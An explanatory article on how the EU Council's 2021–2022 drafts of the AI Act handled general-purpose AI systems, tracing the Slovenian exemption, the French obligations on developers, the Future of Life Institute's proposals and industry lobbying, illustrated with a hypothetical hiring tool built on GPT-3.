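# General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts of the EU AI Act, 2021–2022, and the Future of Life Institute's part in the debate

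## The Commission's proposal and the Slovenian text of November 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risks of their uses. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. Before it could become law, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, had to agree on a text. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can be used for many different tasks. Three governments in turn led the Council's work on such rules. Slovenia drafted an exemption in November 2021, France replaced it with obligations on the systems' makers in May 2022, and under Czechia, in December 2022, the member states agreed on obligations that the Commission would specify later. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned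 with large-scale risks from technology, was among the groups pressing for obligations.

The dispute was about who is responsible for an AI system that has many uses. Customers send text to GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, and get back text such as a translation, an answer, a summary or computer code. A European start-up might build a tool on GPT-3 that ranks job applicants and scores women lower than equally qualified men. OpenAI trained the model and knows what data went into it, but never proposed using it to rank people. The start-up would have chosen the risky use without having seen the training data.

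### Risk follows the intended purpose

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law. According to HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a Stanford University explainer, the proposal combined a broad definition of AI with a list of categories and use cases. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next tier, high-risk systems, covered safety components of regulated products and systems for use in eight sensitive areas, including education, policing and employment. Chatbots and a few other kinds of system had to meet disclosure requirements, while nearly all other systems had no obligations.

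Most of the law's obligations fell on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Before selling the system, it had to carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system met these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider did this check itself. It then signed a declaration of conformity, attached the CE mark and entered the system in a public EU database. After the sale, it had to monitor the system and report serious incidents within 15 days. The largest fines were €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, according to *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence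 Act Proposal*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

These rules depended on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, point out that the proposal relied heavily on the term, since it helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk. A system sold for sorting job applications was high-risk. GPT-3 was not made for a particular task, so it fell into no listed area, and its maker had no obligations under the high-risk chapter. The proposal did not make clear whether recruitment would have become an intended purpose if OpenAI's sales pages had mentioned it among fifty possible applications. Nor did it define general-purpose systems. By its own logic it hardly needed to, because its rules applied to risky uses and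 somebody would always be responsible for the use.

Article 28 was meant to ensure that someone would be responsible as the provider. It turned a distributor, importer, user or other third party into a provider in three situations: when it put a high-risk system on the market or into service under its own name, when it changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, and when it substantially modified a high-risk system. The second and third situations applied only to systems that were already high-risk, which GPT-3 was not. The start-up still counted as a provider because it was selling a high-risk product under its own brand, and it also met the ordinary definition of a provider.

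The start-up therefore bore all the obligations, including some it could not meet. Article 10 required training data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, but OpenAI held most of the data that shaped the tool. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, were to have full access to the training datasets "used by the provider", but the start-up could hand over only what it had. The Commission saw the difficulty and, in a recital of its proposal, called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies downstream. But recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the law and do not themselves create duties.

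### What FLI asked for in August 2021

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes FLI as an independent nonprofit that wants powerful new technologies, above all AI, to benefit people and not cause disasters. FLI began in the United States and was known for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which Risto Uuk writes for a general readership, its two priorities in Europe were the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. Mark Brakel, a member of FLI's staff, submitted its comments on the Commission's proposal. Uuk was then a policy researcher at FLI and is now its head of European policy and research.

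The Commission's feedback round closed on 6 August 2021. JD Supra, a legal news site, counted 304 responses. The Future of Life Institute's response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August. It made ten recommendations, on subjects including manipulation, whistleblowers and regulatory sandboxes (supervised spaces for testing new products).

One of the ten dealt with general-purpose systems. Brakel argued in the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, and that the law should therefore require "a complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", including foreseeable misuses, instead of sorting systems by a limited set of stated purposes. FLI's evidence was bias in GPT-3, which often completed sentences about Muslims with shootings, bombs and murder. *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's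 summary of the paper, highlights this example. FLI gave a plainer example in the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021). The Commission's text would regulate an AI when it assessed students' performance, but not when it gave biased recommendations in educational materials.

This was a bigger change than it may look, because under the Commission's proposal providers would consider foreseeable misuse only after their system had been classed as high-risk. FLI wanted foreseeable misuse to help decide the classification itself. OpenAI could then no longer keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk class by staying silent about hiring, because hiring was a foreseeable use. But a system that handles almost any text has no obvious end of foreseeable uses, so it is unclear how far the assessment would have to go. The reader's summary includes the fair criticism that the paper gave little detail on how the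 assessment would work. The recommendation also leaves open whether OpenAI or the start-up should carry it out, a question FLI took up the following spring in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022).

### How the Council works on a draft

The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the government that holds it is in charge of drafting. Officials from all the member states discuss a proposal in a working party, which for the AI Act was the one on telecommunications and the information society. The presidency collects their comments and circulates a redraft, called a compromise text. This repeats until the member states can agree on a "general approach", the Council's position for negotiations with the Parliament. Drafts are marked LIMITE, which restricts their distribution, so outside groups often depend on leaks. Statewatch, an organisation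 that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the first AI Act redraft online on 29 November 2021, the day the presidency sent it to the delegations.

Portugal opened the discussion in spring 2021, and Slovenia took over in July. The Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), lists eight working-party meetings between July and mid-November. Telecoms ministers met informally in October and asked, among other things, that the law not overburden small companies and start-ups. Eighteen member states sent written comments on the first 29 articles.

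The Slovenian presidency used these to produce a partial redraft, document 14278/21, officially the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It reworked Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes. The presidency did not have time to revise Articles 8 to 22, which contain the high-risk requirements and many of the provider's duties. It also added a new title to the law, consisting of a single article on general-purpose AI.

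### Article 52a

The presidency's reason, given in the progress report, was that someone may build general-purpose technology into another system while the technology's original provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law. The presidency proposed Article 52a, which had four paragraphs, to address this.

Under the first, placing a general-purpose system on the market, putting it into service or using it "shall not, by themselves only," bring the system under the Regulation. The exemption covers all the provisions of the law, not just the high-risk chapter. Even the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine does not apply unless somebody has given the system a purpose that triggers it.

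Under the second paragraph, any person who markets a general-purpose system under its own name, puts it into service or uses it, for an intended purpose that the law regulates, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's responsibilities. This includes the original maker, so if OpenAI had launched its own recruitment service, it would have been the provider of that service. It also includes users. An employer that bypassed the start-up and pasted applications straight into GPT-3 would have become a provider, with the full list of duties rather than the shorter list for users.

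The third paragraph applies the same rule to a company, such as the start-up, that integrates a general-purpose system into a regulated product, whether or not it modifies the system first. The fourth applies the whole article to both open-source and proprietary systems.

Article 52a does not define a general-purpose system. The accompanying recital, 70a, defines such systems loosely as "able to perform generally applicable functions" and gives image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples. It also states the article's legal basis, that such systems have no intended purpose within the meaning of the law. This ruled out the argument about the fifty applications on the sales page. The drafting is a little confused, because the recital begins by referring to people who contribute to AI systems "without being providers"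 and ends by calling the same people "the providers of general purpose AI systems". It says these providers should cooperate with the companies downstream to help them comply, but Article 52a does not require this, so the start-up could ask OpenAI for information about the training data and OpenAI could decline.

| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Slovenian text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, offering GPT-3 for no stated use | Probably no high-risk duties, because GPT-3 has no high-risk purpose | No duties, by express rule; a recital urges cooperation |
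| Start-up selling the ranking tool | All the duties of a high-risk provider | The same |
| Employer that buys the tool | A user's duties: follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs | Much the same |
| Employer that ranks applicants with GPT-3 directly | Arguable | All the duties of a provider |

The practical outcome therefore barely changed for OpenAI and the start-up. The Commission's proposal had not mentioned general-purpose AI systems, and the Slovenian text, the first Council text to name them, explicitly excluded them. Sidley's lawyers told clients that such systems fell outside the Act's scope, while *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note from the digital-policy group Open Future, added the necessary qualification that they stay outside unless someone combines them with a high-risk application.

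### Early arguments for and against

The exclusion fits a law that regulates uses, because many of the high-risk requirements make little sense without a specific use. The Commission's text required a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's intended purpose, for example, and GPT-3's accuracy can only be measured on a particular task. The start-up can test its tool on real job applications, compare the scores of men and women, and have a human recruiter make the final decision. Without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to run assessments for every listed high-risk area on a product whose customers mostly wanted help with marketing copy.

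A version of this case appears in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk. One commenter leaned in favour of the change, arguing that no regulation is better than unsuitable regulation and leaves room for good rules later. The commenter also welcomed the legal clarity. Another thought that a separate article on general-purpose systems made it possible to write rules for them alone, without burdening harmless narrow software, but that the article as drafted let companies avoid conformity assessment for the systems that needed it most.

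That second complaint is hard to answer, because the presidency's reasoning also applies to the start-up. The start-up has as little influence over how OpenAI trained GPT-3 as OpenAI has over what the start-up does with it. If the bias against women comes from the training data, the start-up can detect it and perhaps work around it but cannot remove it at the source. Article 52a addressed only the supplier's lack of influence over how its system is used. It also fitted poorly with what the ministers had asked for in October, since it left a small company with the whole burden and the large supplier with none. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, warned that the exclusion could stifle innovation, and the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) passed this warning on to policymakers.

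Other critics objected to the breadth of the definition. One forum commenter observed that if translation and image recognition count as general-purpose functions, the exemption might cover every commercially relevant AI system. This overstates the exemption, because the second and third paragraphs bring a system back into the Act's scope as soon as someone gives it a regulated use. But the comment does show how much depended on a list of examples in a recital. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary, found "lights and shadows" in the Slovenian redraft as a whole. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), by a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI's Uuk, said more bluntly that the new article still failed to address the harms that general-purpose systems cause.

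The most practical proposal on the forum kept the exemption but added duties for makers. They would watch for high-risk uses of their models, check these against the EU's public database, and report unregistered systems to the authorities. Downstream companies' technical documentation would also have to include facts that only the maker could supply, which would give those companies a reason to insist on getting them.

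In the same progress report, the Slovenian presidency also listed the division of responsibilities along the AI value chain among the issues still open, after several member states had noted that providers would carry most of the obligations. France took over the presidency in January 2022. One of its early drafts, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), moved the article to the front of the law as Article 4a, with a note that it was still under review. By 13 May the article's four paragraphs appeared only as deleted text in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), beneath a new set of obligations for makers of general-purpose AI.

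## The Future of Life Institute's proposals and the French text of May 2022

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) August 2021 submission left open whether OpenAI or the start-up should assess the risks of GPT-3. By March 2022 FLI had settled on OpenAI and drafted legal text to match. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* put general-purpose systems first among its ten topics and proposed a definition and three new articles, 4a, 4b and 4c. A second paper in May, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, repeated the articles and explained at more length what such systems are. On 13 May the French presidency sent the other governments its own Articles 4a, 4b and 4c, which also put obligations on developers but differed from FLI's in much of their content.

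### FLI's draft articles

FLI defined a general-purpose system by what it can do. It had to be "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or question answering, and capable of having many purposes, intended or not. In FLI's example, an image recognition system that can spot both potholes and signs of skin cancer has two purposes. General-purpose systems can have many more, though FLI did not say how many a system needs to qualify. The advantage of this definition is that OpenAI could not avoid it by describing GPT-3 modestly in its sales material.

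FLI's Article 4a set out developers' duties. OpenAI, for example, would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, pass safety information to users and others in the supply chain, check regularly for new risks, and register GPT-3 in the EU database. These duties would apply to every general-purpose system, even if nobody used it for anything risky, because FLI argued that software can move into new fields much faster than the EU can pass new laws. The phrase "to the fullest extent possible" is the proposal's weak spot, because OpenAI would be the first to judge what was possible, and a regulator would need to know a good deal about GPT-3 to dispute its judgment.

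Article 4b required a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to assess products, to examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation before launch. If GPT-3 passed, OpenAI would sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Requiring an outside assessment was stricter than the Commission's rule for the hiring tool, which the start-up could assess on its own. FLI's proposal would have required one for GPT-3 even if all its customers used it only to write marketing copy.

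Under Article 4c, a company that met the conditions of the Commission's Article 28, for instance by selling a high-risk system under its own name, would become "one of the providers". OpenAI and the start-up could then both be providers. However, the next sentence made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which OpenAI's lawyers could have read as releasing it from a provider's obligations. FLI's explanation shows that FLI intended both companies to be responsible.

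### Why the developer?

The Future of Life Institute's main argument was that a single flaw can spread to many products. In its May paper, it pointed out that several hundred more specialised systems can be built on one language system. Its example was again anti-Muslim bias, which could turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and which small companies might discover only by experimenting. If GPT-3 underrates women, every hiring tool built on it may do the same, and every company that sells one has to find the problem separately. This is a good reason to look for bias in the underlying system, but a weaker reason to apply all the high-risk requirements to it, because how much harm a shared flaw does still depends on the product.

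FLI's other argument, which it credited to ALLAI, citing the first paper in the *AIA in-depth* series, concerned small European firms. If the law exempts the developer, downstream companies must make the system meet the high-risk requirements. This may be too expensive for a small company, or technically impossible, since it did not build the model. Even if the developer helps, the small company depends on it and has no proper means of redress when the system causes damage. ALLAI expected that fewer companies would therefore adopt such systems and that innovation would concentrate further among the developers. FLI added that Europe could fall behind the United States and China.

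ALLAI later developed the argument in more detail. In *AIA topics General Purpose AI*, Muller (2023) went through the high-risk requirements one at a time and concluded that developers could meet virtually all of them if the law judged each requirement by the system's reasonably foreseeable uses. Some were requirements that only the developer could meet. Muller proposed classing a general-purpose system as high-risk whenever a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable, and accepted that such systems might then always have to comply, even in harmless applications.

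FLI also argued that developers are best placed to estimate how people will use and misuse their systems. But the same paper reports that GPT-3, trained to process natural language, unexpectedly proved able to write simple programs. If developers cannot predict what their systems can do, they are unlikely to predict everything customers will do with them. FLI conceded that nobody can foresee every use, so its proposed duty to keep checking for new risks is more valuable than the forecast before launch.

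It is also unclear how much work FLI's articles would have saved the start-up. FLI said that assessing GPT-3 once would lower the burden on the hundreds of companies building on it. But its Article 4c still treated the start-up as a provider, and none of the three articles let it rely on OpenAI's CE mark instead of doing its own assessment. The start-up would mainly have gained information about the model and a better model to start from.

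At the end of May, FLI's Risto Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the case in Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy. They opened with a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, but the Act, they wrote, placed all the responsibility for its safety on users. They wanted the law to treat developers as providers and the companies applying their systems as "exactly that: users" (quoted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI*, 2022).

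This went further than FLI's own articles. The start-up would have had only the short list of duties for users, even though it had decided to rank job applicants. A developer cannot test a hiring tool that somebody else designs, so the two-provider version in FLI's papers is easier to defend. The op-ed's description of the Act was also out of date. Open Future dates the op-ed to 30 May, more than two weeks after France had circulated a text that gave developers duties of their own.

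### The French articles

France's draft, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022, document 9029/22), dropped the Slovenian exemption. The stated aim was to balance obligations better between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them.

The definition, in a new Article 3(1b), covers a system that "is intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", and it includes open-source software. GPT-3 clearly qualifies, because OpenAI meant it for many tasks, but a system intended for one task that later proved useful for many might not. The examples are the same as in the Slovenian recital, and the list ends with "and others", which leaves the category open-ended. Muller, commenting on the same wording in the Council's final position, objected that pattern detection is a core function of almost all current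 AI.

Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems are subject only to the Act's bans, its disclosure rules and Article 4b. This holds even if the developer sells a pre-trained model and the customer trains it further, so OpenAI could not argue that GPT-3 was an unfinished product for the start-up to complete.

Article 4b applies to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Since anyone can use GPT-3 to rank job applicants, OpenAI would have had to:

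- run a risk management system (Article 9)
- control the quality of the training data (Article 10)
- write technical documentation (Article 11) and keep it available to the authorities for ten years
- supply instructions for use, with most of the contents that Article 13 prescribes
- meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

It would also have had to register GPT-3, monitor it after the sale and correct it if it did not comply. The list does not include Article 62's duty to report serious incidents.

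Many of these requirements refer to a system's intended purpose, which GPT-3 lacks. France therefore defined "intended purpose", for general-purpose systems, as possible high-risk use. OpenAI would have had to consider GPT-3's accuracy in every use on the high-risk list, including ranking applicants, marking exams and helping the police. On paper this is broader than what ALLAI wanted, because a use can be possible without being reasonably foreseeable.

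Another French amendment would have made the task more manageable. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), which the presidency wrote for ministers, France had already rewritten the risk management rules so that providers would have to address a risk only if it was linked to the system's development and they could take "reasonable and realistic measures" against it. OpenAI, for example, can look for bias against women in GPT-3 and try to reduce it, but it can do little about an employer who never reads the applications.

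France left out Article 12, on logging, and Article 14, on human oversight. It also dropped the opening rule of Article 13, which requires that users be able to interpret a system's output. Muller's analysis suggests that leaving out Articles 12 and 14 was a mistake. Article 12 requires a system to be able to keep records, and a downstream company cannot add this ability if the developer did not build it in. The same is true of the technical side of human oversight.

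The problem is smaller for GPT-3 than this suggests. The start-up sends text to OpenAI and receives text back, so it can log both, and it can let a recruiter overrule the ranking. But it needs OpenAI to find out why GPT-3 ranked one applicant above another, or whether the model has changed.

OpenAI would have carried out the conformity assessment of GPT-3 itself, without an outside assessor, before the model went on sale. It would have checked its technical documentation against the requirements, then confirmed that its development process and its monitoring after sale matched the documentation. The ordinary self-assessment also includes a check of the provider's quality management system, but the French text left out this step.

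For the start-up, the most useful provision was probably Article 4b(5), which required makers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with downstream providers and give them the information they needed to comply. OpenAI could decline such a request under the Slovenian text. It could still withhold some information under the French text, because the cooperation had to preserve trade secrets and intellectual property "as appropriate". A developer might call details of its training data a trade secret, but the start-up would need those details if its tool scored women too low. The start-up kept all its own duties as the provider of a high-risk product.

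### The exemptions

Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had explicitly excluded any high-risk uses in the system's instructions or accompanying information. OpenAI could have avoided these obligations by telling customers not to use GPT-3 for hiring, education, policing or any other high-risk purpose. It would also have had no duty to help downstream companies, since that duty was part of Article 4b. If the start-up had still used the model for a forbidden purpose, it would have had every obligation of a high-risk provider and no right to information.

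France tried to prevent abuse by requiring that the exclusion be in good faith and by voiding it if the provider has "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. The scope of the exemption depends on how a court reads that phrase. Almost anyone who sells a system like GPT-3 has some reason to think that a customer will ignore the instructions, so on a strict reading hardly any developer could use Article 4c. On a lenient reading, OpenAI would lose the exemption only if it knew that particular customers were ranking applicants, which would discourage it from checking how customers use the system.

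The other condition is that a provider who detects or hears of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" must take all necessary measures to stop further misuse. A single start-up selling a biased hiring tool would not count as a trend. The text does not give a baseline for the statistics, and OpenAI would hold most of the relevant data. The text also does not state that a provider who finds such a trend loses the exemption.

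Article 55a(3) also gave micro, small and medium-sized enterprises a blanket exemption from Article 4b. The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff that also stay under certain financial limits. The exemption protected European developers that might one day compete with OpenAI, but it fits badly with FLI's argument about flaws that spread. A company with 200 employees can supply a model to thousands of customers, and under the French text none of them could have demanded information from it.

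### Did France follow FLI?

| | FLI, March and May 2022 | French text, 13 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What the system is able to do | What the provider intends it to do |
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Those with a possible high-risk use, subject to exemptions |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Required in full | Required, taking account of the state of the art |
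| Other high-risk requirements | All, as far as possible | Risk management, data, documentation and most of the instructions; no logging or human oversight |
| Foreseeable misuse | A separate duty to assess it | No separate duty; risk management looks at possible high-risk uses |
| Help for downstream companies | Safety instructions and information | Instructions and a duty to cooperate, with protection for trade secrets |
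| New risks after launch | Regular reassessment | Monitoring after sale |
| EU database | Registration | Registration |
| Conformity assessment | By an outside body | By the provider |
| More than one provider | Express rule | Implied by the duty to help "other providers" |
| Exemptions | None | Good-faith exclusion of high-risk uses; small and medium-sized firms |

FLI treated the French text as a success. In *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) reported it under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and noted that FLI had argued for the change since the Commission's first draft. Jones listed the requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, but did not mention self-assessment or the exemptions. The claim is partly fair, because France had accepted FLI's central point that the developer should have obligations before anybody chooses a risky use. But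 France had not accepted the outside assessment, and it had added exemptions that FLI never asked for.

The agreement between FLI's proposals and the French text does not show that FLI caused the change. FLI proposed Articles 4a to 4c in March and France produced Articles 4a to 4c in May, but FLI could just as well have been following the Council's numbering. FLI wrote in its May paper that the French presidency was reviewing the member states' comments and considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a. The articles also differ in content. FLI's Article 4c makes several companies providers at once, while France's exempts developers.

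The FLI and French definitions both use the phrase "generally applicable functions" and nearly the same examples, but these come from the Slovenian recital of November 2021, so the similarity does not prove that France drew on FLI's proposal either. The recital also had the word "able", which FLI kept and France replaced with "intended by the provider". France therefore departed from FLI on the one point where FLI had stressed its own approach.

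France had other sources for the idea. According to its progress report, it prepared its redrafts using written comments from the member states, most of which had sent suggestions on the later articles by the end of January. In Parliament, the German conservative Axel Voss had already suggested covering general-purpose systems in some form, as FLI acknowledged. ALLAI was making the argument about small firms. The event that Jones places just before the French announcement was an FLI workshop for parliamentary assistants, who work for the Parliament and did not help draft the Council's text. FLI may still have spoken to French officials or to governments that sent comments, but neither its papers nor its newsletter describes such a meeting.

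### The meeting of 17 May

The governments discussed the French articles in the Council's telecoms working party on 17 May. The minutes became public through freedom-of-information requests by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Drawing on them, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) reports that the proposal caused considerable debate. Some member states welcomed it, while others insisted that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation". Schyns does not say which governments, or how many, took each side.

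By this point, the Commission supported both defining general-purpose AI and including such systems in the Act. According to earlier minutes, it had thought the Act did not need a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated".

In its progress report, dated the day before the meeting, the presidency presented general-purpose AI as a matter it had dealt with and left it off the list of main outstanding issues. This was optimistic, because the member states were still divided when France's term ended on 30 June and Czechia took over the articles.

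## Objections from technology companies and the US government, and the replies

According to the New Statesman, critics including influential members of the European Parliament called France's articles too weak, while industry groups said they went too far. The Washington think tank Brookings (2022) described one change the Council was considering as unusual and harmful.

Industry had made much of its case before the French text appeared. In August 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) asked that a user that develops a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should itself have to meet the high-risk requirements. Slovenia's Article 52a came close to granting this. After France dropped that article, companies and trade associations spent the second half of 2022 trying to restore something like it. They wrote to the Commission, the Parliament and the Czech government, which chaired the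 Council from July.

### "Purpose neutral"

Google sent the Commission a paper on general-purpose AI on 11 July 2022. In the Time magazine article *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*, Perrigo (2023) reported that Google called such systems "purpose neutral" in the paper and argued that they are not high-risk in themselves, because nobody intends them for a specific purpose. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, had made a similar argument at a Politico conference in April. According to Schyns, Google sponsored the event, and two of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act also appeared.

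The argument resumed on 27 September, when BSA (2022), a software trade association that Microsoft founded, led a joint statement by ten associations urging the EU institutions to reject the new proposals. They said the proposals would overturn the Act's risk-based approach. In November AmCham EU, the chamber that speaks for American companies in Europe, argued in its *AI Act updated position* (2022) that general-purpose tools are not AI systems until a customer gives them a use, and that whoever decides the intended purpose should have the provider's duties. It asked the Parliament and the Council to go back to the Commission's proposal.

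This correctly describes how the Commission's proposal worked, but France had not classed GPT-3 as high-risk. It had applied some of the high-risk requirements to OpenAI because a customer might use GPT-3 for a high-risk purpose, which could happen even if OpenAI has no such purpose in mind. The start-up's hiring tool inherits GPT-3's flaws whatever OpenAI intended. Adam Leon Smith, who represented UK industry in the EU's AI standards group, told Tech Monitor that the risk is arguably greater when somebody uses a component in a way its developers did not envisage.

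Google also complained to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to makers of general-purpose systems. The text did not do this, because the start-up still had every duty of a high-risk provider.

BSA had a better example than GPT-3. It described a developer selling a tool that extracts information from documents, ranging from university transcripts to government forms, for customers to adapt. The possibility that a university would use the tool to select students was enough to bring it under Article 4b. The developer would then have to assess risks across very different sectors, even though the product mostly saves people typing. The objection is strong here because the French test depended only on whether a high-risk use was possible, not on whether it was likely.

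Mozilla (2022) also noted that the proposed definitions were broad, covering many ordinary models for tasks such as object detection, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold as cloud services. Unlike BSA, Mozilla worried that because the definitions covered so much of the industry, exempting the original providers would leave a great many smaller firms with the work of complying.

FLI staff had by then proposed a different definition, in a paper that Gutierrez, Aguirre, Uuk and colleagues published on 5 October. Ten civil society groups, including FLI, Access Now and European Digital Rights, used it and credited the paper in a letter of 25 October, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Under this definition, a system is general-purpose if it can handle a range of different tasks, either as it stands or after adaptation, and if nobody "intentionally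 and specifically" trained it for some of them. GPT-3 easily qualifies because it learned to write simple programs without anyone intending it to, while a model that only detects objects probably does not qualify. The definition would have met part of the industry's complaint about breadth. It would also have made the "purpose neutral" argument irrelevant, because the maker's intentions would no longer matter. But the letter gives no minimum for a "range" of tasks, so the document reader remains a borderline case.

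### Can the maker foresee the uses?

The most common practical objection was that a maker cannot know what its customers will build. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems would find the Act's requirements on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". France had left the article on human oversight out of its list of requirements, so that part of the objection did not apply.

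The most sweeping version of this objection came in the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), sent on 7 November to the three Czech ministers responsible for digitisation, industry and European affairs. Microsoft was one co-signatory among a number of companies and academic institutions, although Schyns presents the letter as Microsoft's own. The signatories wanted no section on general-purpose AI in the Act. They argued that such software could have hundreds or thousands of uses, and that a developer who does not know the purpose cannot comply with "any of the requirements for high risk".

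The word "any" is too strong, because OpenAI can document how it trained GPT-3, and examine the training data for bias, without knowing who its customers are. France had already limited the risk-management duty to risks linked to the system's development that the provider could reasonably address. The objection is much stronger for accuracy, which depends on the task. The EU accepted the general point in December, when it agreed with the United States in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) that accuracy figures alone cannot settle whether a system is fit to deploy, because that also depends on the context.

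OpenAI's own lobbying paper weakens the claim that makers do not know how their systems will be used. Three OpenAI staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) cites an official record showing they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the visitors did not say what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. The company told Time the following year that policymakers had requested the paper, which it said described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft.

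In the white paper, OpenAI said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 "to determine eligibility for employment", but might support one who used it to draft job advertisements for a person to review. OpenAI had therefore foreseen a use very like the start-up's ranking tool and decided not to support it. It also explained that it could enforce such decisions because customers reached GPT-3 only through its servers, so it could review them when they signed up, monitor their applications and stop repeated abuse.

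Makers who publish a model for download cannot do this, because they have no list of customers. BSA warned that continuous monitoring of a tool that handles personal data could conflict with the EU's data protection law.

In the 25 October letter, ten signatories proposed dividing responsibility according to each company's "level of control, resources and capabilities". Makers would meet all the high-risk requirements before sale, while the companies applying a system would handle human oversight and any documentation, logging and testing specific to their use, above all for uses that the maker could not reasonably foresee. For FLI this was a sensible retreat from the May op-ed, in which Uuk and Shrishak had wanted the companies applying a system to count merely as users. The proposal is still untidy, because makers would have to meet the human oversight and logging requirements in full,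 yet the letter also assigns both tasks to the companies downstream and does not explain what a maker's share of human oversight would be.

The signatories addressed the letter to members of the European Parliament, not to the Council.

### OpenAI's complaint about Article 4c

OpenAI's main concern with the French articles was Article 4c, which exempts makers that rule out high-risk uses, but it did not ask officials to delete the articles. OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption, but feared that it would lose it if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. A company that studies how people might misuse its system will find such reasons, so the rule gives companies an incentive not to study misuse.

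This is the industry's best objection, because it concerns something France actually wrote and an incentive that works against the law's purpose. FLI had good reason to agree, since it wanted makers to keep checking for new risks.

OpenAI's remedy is less convincing. It proposed to delete that condition and to exempt a maker that excludes high-risk uses, periodically assesses possible misuse and takes "reasonable mitigation measures". This would reward companies for looking for misuse, but a company could then know of widespread misuse and keep its exemption as long as its countermeasures were reasonable, which the company itself would be the first to judge. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who read the paper for Time, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

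OpenAI may also have been too confident about its own position. Article 4c required a provider to exclude "any high-risk uses", but the white paper states elsewhere that OpenAI "generally disallows most" of them, which would not have met the requirement.

### Who spoke for small firms?

BSA's ten associations argued that the French articles would hurt open-source development and innovation. They claimed that open-source developers would have to comply at every phase of development, even if they put nothing on the market, and that everyone who contributed code would be responsible (quoted in Open Future, *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI*, 2022).

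The French text does not support this. Its duties fell on providers, and a volunteer who fixes a bug in someone else's system is not a provider. Leon Smith added that the exclusion clause kept the burden small, since open-source software usually comes with legal documents anyway and developers would need only "an extra line or two".

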